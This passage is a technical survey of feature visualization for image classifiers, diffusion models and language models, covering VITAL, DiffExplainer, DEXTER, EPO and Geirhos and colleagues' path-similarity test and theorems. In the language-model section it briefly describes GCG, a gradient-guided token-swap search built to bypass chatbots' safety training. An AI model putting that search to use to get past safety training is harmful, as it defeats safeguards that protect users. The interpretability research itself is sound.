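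A further study with 42 people was a better test, because participants had to choose which of two partly covered images a unit would favour. For nine units inside ResNet50, they were right 95.2 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with 2017-style visualizations. These percentages are consistent with 120, 112 and 110 right answers out of 126, so VITAL probably led MACO by eight answers. The reported results don't include a group that answered without visualizations. In a pilot for the MACO study, people without them were right 83 percent of the time on one version of this task. If the covered areas were similarly easy here, most of the right answers had little to do with the visualizations.

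VITAL is still useful for polysemantic units because a researcher can sort the reference patches into groups and make an image for each group. For channel 485 of a ResNet50 layer, this gave separate images of a burrito and a dog's body. The images are best read as a summary of the reference patches as the network represents them.

### Steering a diffusion model with text

A text-to-image diffusion model has been trained on a much wider range of pictures than the 2016 generator. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) uses one as the prior and searches for a prompt. The model's text encoder represents each word as a list of numbers, and *Diffexplainer* optimizes such lists directly to produce a "soft prompt", which need not correspond to any real word. At each step, it generates an image from new random noise, runs the image through the classifier and passes the gradient back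 to the prompt. Using new noise each time keeps the prompt from working for only one starting point.

Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator hid biases because it could only draw what it had learned from its training data. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, the older generator drew bees, while DiffExplainer drew flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer drew dogs, snow and trees but no sled. These are plausible signs that the classifier relies on the surroundings. But a diffusion model is also a prior, and the researchers admit that their search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images. Giving the classifier photographs of flowers without bees would test whether flowers alone are enough to activate the "bee" output. Generators of the older kind can also leave out the named object, as the captioning example shows.

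The best evidence for DiffExplainer comes from a bias its developers created. They trained a classifier to estimate age from photographs of faces in which each age range was paired with one ethnic group, and DiffExplainer's images showed the pairing. They also asked 100 computer science students to rate from 1 to 5 how closely generated images resembled highlighted parts of photographs. DiffExplainer averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for feature attack, which alters an input image to activate a feature more strongly.

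In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) replaced the soft prompt with real words so that people could read it. BERT, a language model, fills in the blanks in a sentence. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates an image from the sentence, and the image is fed to the classifier. The search adjusts only a few extra inputs that influence BERT's choice of words, and leaves all three models unchanged. The gradient from the classifier was too weak for this to work well, so DEXTER also records which words have produced the best activations and trains the extra inputs to steer BERT towards them.

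Carnemolla and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on 30 classes, half linked to spurious features and half to core features, which belong to the object itself. They generated 100 images per class, and the table shows the average number of images that activated the target class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43 | 86 |
| ChatGPT description | 41 | 79 |
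| DiffExplainer caption | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

For classes with core features, the class name alone did almost as well as DEXTER. Stable Diffusion can draw a tiger from the word "tiger", so a good picture of a tiger is weak evidence about the classifier. DEXTER's advantage is in the classes with spurious features, which the class name doesn't mention. But there were only 15 of these classes and the results varied widely, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In some tests, the search started with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and DEXTER still recovered features of the right class. This suggests that the starting words don't determine the content.

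Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can't carry everything a unit responds to. A unit may detect a particular curve or a mixture of textures that no phrase describes. Their argument uses the tilted distribution $q_\beta$ introduced earlier, which reaches an average activation of $m$ while staying as close as possible to $p$, here the diffusion model's own distribution. If a prompt gives a distribution $q$ with an average activation of at least $m$, then

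$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\|p) \;\geq\; \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta).$$

So if no prompt can produce $q_\beta$, every prompt that activates the unit strongly enough moves further from $p$ than $q_\beta$ does. The inequality doesn't determine how much further in practice.

When DEXTER could choose only one word, an average of 44 out of 100 images activated the target class, compared with 75 when it could choose several. In a study with 100 online participants, people more often matched DEXTER's images to the highlighted parts of photographs by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's images by shape, texture and colour. This difference is consistent with real words losing visual detail that a soft prompt can keep.

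However, the objection is easy to overstate. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, DiffExplainer's prompts activated DINOv3's features nearly as strongly as their own method did, although people found it harder to see what DiffExplainer's images had in common. The objection is also weaker for class outputs, which have names, than for features inside a network, which often don't.

### Testing where the content comes from

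A researcher can check for content that comes from the prior by keeping the prior fixed and changing everything else:

1. Fix the generator or diffusion model, any reference images, the settings and the random seeds.
2. Make images for the unit and for perhaps 20 others in the same layer. If grass appears in nearly all of them, it is no evidence about this unit in particular.
3. Replace the network's weights with random ones and make the images again. Whatever remains can't come from what the network learned.

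Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with the wrong colour order is a precedent. Their generator could also draw normal colours, so the wrong colours must have come from the network. If only the weights of the class output were randomized, VITAL's standard class images would not change, so they would fail this narrower version of the third step.

The test can still miss content that the prior adds in response to the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to floppy ears. A strong prior will probably produce a whole dog, because floppy ears in its training pictures usually belonged to dogs. The dog disappears when the researcher switches to a different unit or uses random weights, so the researcher wrongly attributes the whole dog to the unit. To catch this error, the researcher has to edit the picture, for example by erasing everything except the ears, and measure the activation again. Making another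 image with a weaker prior such as MACO also helps, because MACO has no learned link between ears and dogs.

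## Adapting the procedure to transformers, diffusion models and language models

Several details of the 2017 recipe suit GoogLeNet in particular. It averages a filter's activation over a grid of positions, shifts the image by about the spacing of that grid, and relies on being able to change any part of the input slightly. One or more of these details don't fit other kinds of network, and what counts as a natural input also differs.

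| Network | What the search changes | Natural input | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Pixels | A photograph | What excites the unit across the image |
| Diffusion model | A compressed image | A compressed image with the right amount of noise for one time-step | What excites the unit at that time-step |
| Language model | Whole words or pieces of words | Text that is probable under a language model | Which short texts excite the unit |

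### Vision transformers

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, splits an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers. It uses a 197th list, the class token, to classify the image. Twelve blocks update the lists. In each block, an attention layer moves information between the lists. A feed-forward layer then expands each list to 3,072 numbers, applies a function similar to a ReLU, and shrinks the list back to 768.

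*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that a vision transformer has no standard set of neurons, and treats each of the 197 × 768 entries as a neuron. Most visualizations instead use something closer to a channel, maximizing the sum $\sum_p h_{p,i}$ of entry $i$ over every patch's list.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that whether an image is readable depends on which list the entry comes from. Attention uses lists called keys, queries and values to determine what moves between patches, and the images for these were mostly fine-grained noise. The images for the expanded list of 3,072 numbers were readable. They suspect that each entry in the shorter lists has to represent several concepts. They used a smoothness penalty and random shifts, as others had for convolutional networks, but also added noise and randomly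 changed the brightness and contrast of each colour. They made images for 38 models this way.

In a vision transformer, every patch can influence every other from the first block on, so units have no small receptive fields. But Ghiasi and colleagues found that most activations stay local. The optimized image for one feature looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, the feature was active on the road but not on the lizard. The exception is the last block, which spreads the same information to all patches. When the researchers applied the final classifier to a single patch instead of the class token, accuracy fell only from 84 to 76 percent on average. For a unit in that block, the activation map is therefore a poor guide to which part of the image matters.

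In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used the same procedure, with Fourier coordinates and random transformations, on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks. Judged by eye, the transformer's class images were more diffuse than the others and had no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. But they also report that the search gets harder as models grow, and ViT-B/16 has 86 million weights while the largest convolutional network has about 26 million. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of attention from that of model size.

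Results from Görgün and colleagues suggest that transformers are not uniquely difficult. In their CLIP test, only 2.8 percent of the 2017-style class images for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were recognized, which was almost as poor a result as for ViT-L-16. The highest share, 10.3 percent, was for another transformer, ViT-L-32. Size alone doesn't make the search fail either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* describes gradient ascent through a 40-layer transformer, using the same settings for seven brain regions. The images for MT, a region that responds to motion, contained radial streaks, although the search could produce only still images.

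Many researchers avoid the difficulty by using photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses them to interpret SAE features from three transformers, and reports that showing the most activating patch and class along with the whole image made the features much easier to interpret.

A unit's preferred image can also depend on when the unit runs. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studied a transformer that applies the same block, with the same weights, 12 times. For three neurons, the optimized images changed from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns at later ones. These neurons only illustrate the problem, but it is unavoidable in diffusion models.

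### Diffusion models

The last section used diffusion models as the prior, whereas here a diffusion model is the network under study. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and removes noise from it over as many as 1,000 time-steps. A unit may do different things at different time-steps, so "the image that most excites this unit" is incomplete unless the time-step is specified.

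Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, developed a method called latent visualization by optimization. They tested it on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, in a version fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. It has six steps:

1. Find the time-steps at which the feature is active. Run the model on its training set, record the 20 most active features at each time-step, and count how often the chosen feature is among them. Pick up to three peaks, at least 100 time-steps apart, and make a separate visualization for each.
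2. Make a starting image by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates a picture. Steer only at time-steps where the feature is active.
3. Encode this picture as a latent $z$. The search changes $z$ instead of pixels, because sending the gradient through the image decoder is about ten times slower and adds checkerboards.
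4. Mix in fresh noise, in the proportion that the model's training used for the chosen time-step.
5. Compute the gradient of the feature's activation, reduce its fine detail, and change $z$, with penalties that keep its values in the usual range.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 100 rounds, with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, then decode $z$ into an image.

The noisy input in step 4 is

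$$z_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the time-step $t$ gets noisier. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, for example, the input is 0.8 times the latent plus 0.6 times the noise. Without it, the model would receive a clean latent at a time-step where it had always received a noisy one in training. In practice, the noise improved some images and spoiled others, so the researchers tried both and kept the better result. Images made without it show a response to an input that the model would not normally meet at that time-step.

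The two penalties in step 5 are

$$R_{\text{range}} = \text{mean}\big(\max(0, |z|-3)^2\big), \qquad R_{\text{moment}} = |\text{mean}(z)| + |\text{sd}(z) - 1|.$$

Most values in a normal latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder turns values outside this range into oversaturated colours, so the range penalty discourages them. A latent with every value at 2.9 would incur no range penalty, but its moment penalty would be 3.9, because its mean would be 2.9 instead of 0 and its standard deviation 0 instead of 1.

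Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared raw channels with SAE features from the same layer. They tuned the method by inspecting the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, and described four units in detail.

| Unit | What the images show | Highest activation | In normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Fur, eyes, noses, paws and feathers mixed together | 14.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at time-step 1, noise at 181 and 401 | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
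| SAE feature 9984 | Strokes from top left to bottom right at every peak | 10.6 | At most 3 to 4 |
| SAE feature 10331 | A human figure at time-steps 381 and 621, a plain image at 121 | 6.7 | |

Feature 10331 was least often among the most active features at time-step 621, yet its activation reached 6.7 there and only 1.8 at time-step 121. How often a feature ranks among the most active is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it can respond.

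Feature 9984 is the best evidence for the method. The training pictures that activate it have no object or texture in common, and their shared diagonal layout is easy to miss. The diagonal probably didn't come from the starting image, because the steered pictures had no consistent diagonal structure. This matters because the search depends heavily on its starting image. Without a steered image, every unit tested gave noise. During tuning, a house-like shape appeared for raw channel 5, but it also appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed.

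The general claim that SAE features give clearer images than raw channels has weaker support. The researchers judged the images only by eye, without outside raters or a score. Three of the four units in the table are not among the first 30, so they can't show how common clear features are. The settings also differed, since raw channels got smoothness constraints and a steering strength of 50, while SAE features got the moment penalty and a strength of 500. The paper explains the raw channels' muddled images as adversarial, partly because the channels' activations far exceed the normal range, but feature 9984 also reached more than two and a half times its usual maximum. A simple next test would be to measure feature 9984 on new pictures with diagonals running in each direction.

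### Language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A computer can calculate the gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it gives a list that doesn't match any token. Replacing that list with the nearest token's embedding can lose most of the activation.

Researchers therefore swap whole tokens and use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ is the replacement's, the estimated change in activation is

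$$\Delta s \approx (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e s.$$

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible token at every position. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for bypassing chatbots' safety training, tests a random sample of the swaps with the most favourable estimates and keeps the one that works best. The estimate is accurate for tiny changes, but swapping a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that swaps with more favourable estimates were hardly more likely to help, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

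GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a reward for fluent text and maximized

$$s(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\log p(t),$$

where $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, $p(t)$ is its probability according to a language model, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of fluency. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

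1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10.
2. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for one of the 512 most promising at that position.
3. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best one for each $\lambda$.
4. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and continue from there, because the search often gets stuck.

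This gives a range of prompts from fluent to garbled. Perplexity measures how improbable text is per token, and is typically around 40 for 12-token pieces of Pythia's training data. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, a prompt with a perplexity of 57 reached an activation of 4.6, and one with a perplexity of about 14,600 reached 6.8.

Another neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found responses to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unnatural combinations such as "ie example, if", which a scan of ordinary text would probably miss. But 60 runs from different starting prompts reached maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can badly underestimate how strongly a neuron can respond. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated texts, which can't be seen from the prompts that activate it most.

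Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to SAE features. They had thought one feature detected prohibitions, but the optimized prompts were mostly about meetings. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found similar cases among 205 features. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it detected recent celebrities, but prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) used a related search to find prompts that make a language model less sycophantic.

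The best search method depends on whether the prompt has to be fluent. When Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100, EPO beat GCG on 92 percent of features. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations on 486 features without considering fluency, and GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of them. Their method, ADAPT, beat GCG on 70 percent. It first builds prompts from tokens the language model predicts, then alternates between gradient-guided swaps and swaps the model predicts.

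The comparison with dataset examples also depends on the perplexity limit. EPO beat the strongest dataset example on 95 percent of Graham and colleagues' features. When Thompson and colleagues accepted only prompts with a perplexity below about 400, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO. They tested random directions rather than SAE features, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

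Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency helps people. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features, and adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the scores. Prompts with higher activations tended to score better (a correlation of 0.65). This is plausible because people can read tokens, whereas optimizing pixels can raise an activation through changes too small to see. However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples, and the top score required a prompt to match those examples, so the scoring couldn't reward a prompt for revealing something the dataset had missed.

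A language model does have one advantage over an image classifier, which is that $p(t)$ is available. Maximizing Thompson and colleagues' objective is the same as finding the most probable text under

$$q(t) \propto p(t)\,e^{(n/\lambda)\,s(t)},$$

which is the tilted distribution that Zhou and colleagues proposed for images, with $\beta = n/\lambda$. EPO looks only for the peak of this distribution, though, so Shabalin and colleagues warn that fluent prompts are not representative text. Their own search kept starting prompts with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model gave these a high probability at the very beginning of a text. They had to put the model's usual chat opening in front of each prompt to stop it.

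## Checking whether the image is a reliable guide to the unit

A classifier can produce the same output through different intermediate units. A photograph of a husky activates units for edges and fur in the earlier layers, then units for ears and snouts, and finally the "husky" output. An optimized image might strongly activate that output through a largely different set of units, in which case it would be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs of huskies.

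The route therefore matters to anyone who takes the image to show what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a test of the route and proved several theorems about how much anyone can learn about a unit from the image that activates it most. They first released the work in 2023, and other researchers soon responded.

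### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test compares visualizations with photographs. It uses class outputs, because everyone knows which photographs a "husky" output is supposed to respond to. It has four steps:

1. Make several visualizations of a class output.
2. Run them through the network, along with photographs of the same class and of other classes, and record every activation in every layer.
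3. In each layer, compute how similar the activations are for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualization with a photograph of its own class.
4. Put the last of these similarities on a scale set by the other two.

The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each activation with its rank in the list, so for two lists of activations $a$ and $b$ with ranks $R(a)$ and $R(b)$,

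$$r(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(a), R(b)\big)}{\mathrm{sd}\big(R(a)\big)\,\mathrm{sd}\big(R(b)\big)}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The lists (0, 1, 5) and (0, 10, 11) have a correlation of 1 because their values are in the same order. Ignoring the size of the values is useful because optimized images often produce far larger activations than photographs do.

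The scale is

$$\text{path similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for the three kinds of pair. If photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.6 in some layer, photographs of different classes 0.2, and visualizations and photographs of the same class 0.3, the path similarity is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25. The visualization has gone a quarter of the way from an unrelated photograph to a photograph of the right class.

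Geirhos and colleagues ran the test on InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which has 138 layers counting every intermediate step. The largest layer has 802,816 activations. They estimated that making every comparison between photographs of different classes would take about 1,800 years, so they chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and computed a sample of the comparisons. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

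The path similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same pattern.

### What a score near zero means

A score of 0 means that a visualization of a husky has about as much in common with a photograph of a husky as a photograph of a pizza does, not that the network processes the visualization as noise.

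Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. They base their argument on the later layers with low scores, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described units for complex patterns and parts of objects. A good visualization of a husky should activate the same units in those layers as a photograph of a husky.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed just because they look unlike anything in the training data. The researchers tested this by recomputing the two photograph baselines with less familiar photographs. One set, ImageNet-V2, has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10 to 15 percent less accurate on it. The other, NINCO, contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations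 were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, although optimized images may be much stranger to the network than anything in NINCO.

Layout may explain part of the gap. The correlation includes the neurons at every position in a layer, and a snout on the left activates different neurons in a channel than a snout on the right. Photographs of one class often share a rough layout, with the animal in the middle and the ground below, while a 2017-style image scatters fragments across the frame. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout rather than content.

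The scale can also exaggerate small differences. If the two baselines in a layer are 0.22 and 0.20, a visualization at 0.19 scores −0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the baselines were less than 0.01 apart and smoothed the scores over seven neighbouring layers. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the score for any single layer.

The rise in the last third is less reassuring than it looks, because the search pushes up the class output. The activations just before that output therefore have to resemble those for photographs of the class, whatever happened in earlier layers. Görgün and colleagues found an example in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, where they mapped the activations for five breeds of dog. The activations for images from DeepInversion, one of the methods they compared with VITAL, fell among those for photographs of the right breed, although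 it is hard to recognize a dog in the images.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers made sparse edits to a blank white image until a model's numerical summary of the image closely matched its summary of a target. The resulting images look nothing like the target to a person. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply and recovered only as the photograph came to dominate the blend. This drop suggests that the edited image was not simply a faint version of the photograph.

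The evidence is also limited to the class outputs of one network and one method of visualization. Geirhos and colleagues note that other networks might give different results. They made the images with Lucent's default of 512 steps, a fifth of the number in the published 2017 settings, and longer searches tend to give better images. They did not test units inside the network, which have no corresponding class to take photographs from. A researcher could use the photographs that activate such a unit most, but the score would then depend on how the researcher chose them.

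### Passing is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for an image to be a reliable guide to the unit. They imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds only to grass, but the visualization shows realistic cows on grass. The network would process this image much as it processes photographs of cows, so the image would pass the test, but a person would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

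Dataset examples pass the test automatically because they are photographs. But a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch activated the unit. The test measures whether the network processes an image as it processes photographs, not whether a person can correctly tell from the image what activates the unit.

An image might also be informative without passing. A line drawing of a husky would probably activate the early layers very differently from a photograph, and it might fail in some later layers too, but it would still show a person what a husky looks like. A low score is a good reason to distrust an image, but it doesn't prove that a particular interpretation of it is wrong.

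Similar activations don't show which units are responsible for the output either. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of attribution, therefore adds an intervention to its layer-by-layer comparison of activations. An intervention would also help here, such as switching off the units that respond most to photographs of huskies and checking whether the "husky" output falls equally for the photographs and the visualization.

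### Later methods that ran the test

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied to the criticism in *Prototype Generation* with a stricter form of feature visualization. They compared the internal activations for its images with those for photographs and reported that the images follow natural activation paths.

They later entered a competition to identify faults that the organizers had planted in a network. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that they had to change their objective for it. Maximizing the class score, as in their 2023 method, tended to hide subtler features, including the planted ones, behind stronger features that the network had learned normally. So images can follow natural paths and still leave out what an investigator is looking for.

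*Feature Accentuation* (2024) ran the test on more classes. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximizes

$$s(x) - \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|,$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $h$ gives the activations in an early layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full method also applies the same random transformations to both images.) The image can therefore change in ways that raise the unit's activation, but the early layers must continue to respond to it much as they did to the photograph.

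The researchers applied this to 1,751 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and measured Pearson correlations in InceptionV1. Conventional visualizations again did poorly. On average, the new images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other, which is a score above 1 on Geirhos and colleagues' scale.

The comparison left out each image's correlation with its own starting photograph, which would have been trivially high. Even so, part of the success comes from starting each image as a correctly classified photograph of the right class. Without the penalty, the images drifted away from natural paths. A very strong penalty kept the early layers natural but lowered the scores in later ones.

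A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is better. The average of many faces resembles each face more than two randomly chosen faces resemble each other, but it doesn't show which features someone uses to recognize a face. *Feature Accentuation* also shows how an image can mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the "school bus" output, the iguana acquired features of a school bus. The original photograph strongly inhibited that output, yet a viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in it. The researchers therefore recommend adding an attribution map, which shows where in the original photograph the feature is present.

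VITAL would probably do well on the test almost by design, because it optimizes images to match the activations of real photographs. For methods like this, a high score is mostly evidence that the optimization worked.

### Understanding as prediction

The test evaluated one set of images. Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any image that maximizes a unit's activation could be a reliable guide to the unit. By their standard, someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its activation $s(x)$ for a new image $x$. This standard is more practical than that of Zhou and colleagues, who define a unit's meaning by a distribution of images.

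They assume that the search works perfectly and that the observer gets four things: the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations. Together these are

$$\Phi(s) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, s_{\min},\, s_{\max}).$$

This is generous, because a real search may miss the best image and most visualizations don't include the lowest one.

To turn these four things into predictions, the observer needs what Geirhos and colleagues call a decoder, $D$. It takes $\Phi(s)$ and returns a predicted activation for every possible image. A decoder could be a formula, a computer program or a person who looks at the pictures and guesses, and the theorems apply to all of them.

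A decoder with no insight into the unit can always predict the midpoint between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, and it will never be wrong by more than half the range. A visualization is useful for prediction only if it lets the observer do better than this.

Two simple functions show why that is difficult. Let $x$ be a number from 0 to 1, such as a measure of how clearly a snout appears in an image. One unit computes $x^{10}$ and another computes $1-(1-x)^{10}$.

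| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{10}$ | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 1 |
| $1-(1-x)^{10}$ | 0 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so $\Phi$ is the same for both. But the first responds only to a nearly perfect snout, while the second responds strongly to a faint one. At $x=0.5$, their activations are 0.001 and 0.999. A decoder receives the same information about both units, so it must make the same prediction, which will be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them.

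Theorem 1 generalizes this. Take any decoder $D$ and any function $s$ of a certain type, such as the functions that a neural network can compute. There is always another function $s'$ of the same type with $\Phi(s') = \Phi(s)$ and

$$\max_x \big|\,s'(x) - D(\Phi(s'))(x)\,\big| \;\geq\; \frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{2}.$$

No decoder can guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint guess. The proof uses two functions much like those above. One stays at its minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and then climbs to its maximum, while the other reaches its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the full range, so any prediction must be wrong by at least half that range for one of them.

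Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the observer only has to say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Write $m$ for the midpoint, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Unless $s$ is constant, there is again a function $s'$ of the same type with $\Phi(s') = \Phi(s)$, and some image $x$ for which

$$\mathbf{1}\big[s'(x) > m\big] \neq \mathbf{1}\big[D(\Phi(s'))(x) > m\big].$$

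So the decoder puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint.

### What the observer would have to know

Knowing something about the function in advance might help the observer. The table lists the cases that Geirhos and colleagues considered. "No" means that for practically every function of that type, there is another with the same $\Phi$ that the decoder gets badly wrong.

| What the observer knows | Meaning | Can the observer predict $s(x)$, exactly or approximately? | Can the observer tell whether $s(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
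|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any function | No | No |
| Neural network | Built from weighted sums and simple functions | No | No |
| Trained neural network | Has the lowest possible error on some data | No | No |
| Limited slope | Never changes faster than a known rate $L$ | Not in general | Only if $L$ is small |
| Piecewise affine | Made of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| Monotonic | Never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
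| Convex | Never curves downwards | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Affine, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | The same for every input | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half, which is still too large for a useful prediction.

The most surprising "no" is for weighted sums of several inputs, because a first-layer filter is also a weighted sum, and activation maximization gives a perfect picture of it. The results differ because the theorems constrain every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. The image that maximizes the sum then has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. For instance, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest when the two pixels are black and highest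 when both are white. But if only the first pixel is white, they give 0.9 and 0.1.

Under Erhan and colleagues' limit on the overall size of the image, the image that most activates a unit is proportional to the unit's weights, so the observer could tell the two units apart by their visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that removing the limits on pixels or adding regularization could make weighted sums predictable. Constraints on the image therefore affect what an observer can learn about the unit from it, as well as how it looks.

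A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. Suppose again that a unit's activation rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$. If the slope can never exceed 1, the graph between those points must be a straight line, so the observer knows every value there. With a limit of 1.2, the activation at $x=0.5$ must be between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

### How far the theorems apply to real networks

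The theorems are about worst-case guarantees, and the worst case may be far from the usual one for two reasons. First, the error in Theorem 1 is the largest error on any possible image, so a decoder that predicted every photograph correctly but failed on one image of static would count as a failure. Second, the functions in the proofs disagree over a wide range of inputs, but those inputs need not look like photographs.

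The result for trained networks is also weaker than its name suggests. It covers any function that has the lowest possible error on some dataset, and the dataset in the proof is artificial, with inputs spread evenly over the whole range and labels generated by the counterexample function itself. No one has shown that training on photographs produces such functions. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, although they argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

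In some experiments, people who see optimized images predict a unit's response better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because an observer can be right about a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that for every function an observer predicts correctly, there is another with the same images that the observer would get wrong, and that they know of no way to tell in advance which kind a unit is. But real units are not a random draw from all possible functions. If training usually produces units that observers can predict, optimized images could be useful most of the time, even without a guarantee.

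More images may help, depending on which ones. Two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them, so the theorems still apply to a set of strongly activating images, whether optimized or photographs. Images that activate the unit moderately are more informative. For example, a single measurement at $x = 0.5$ distinguishes $x^{10}$ from $1-(1-x)^{10}$.

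Some evidence suggests that smoother units are easier to understand. Training a network to resist adversarial examples tends to make its responses change less abruptly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that visualizations of a ResNet50 trained this way helped people more than visualizations of the ordinary version did.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for the same effect among 84 units of InceptionV1. They started the search from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would not change. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. The correlation weakened when they included all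 512 steps. They also measured linearity by how far the search strayed from a straight line, and found no relationship with interpretability (0.02). They regard the result as preliminary.

### Exploring and confirming

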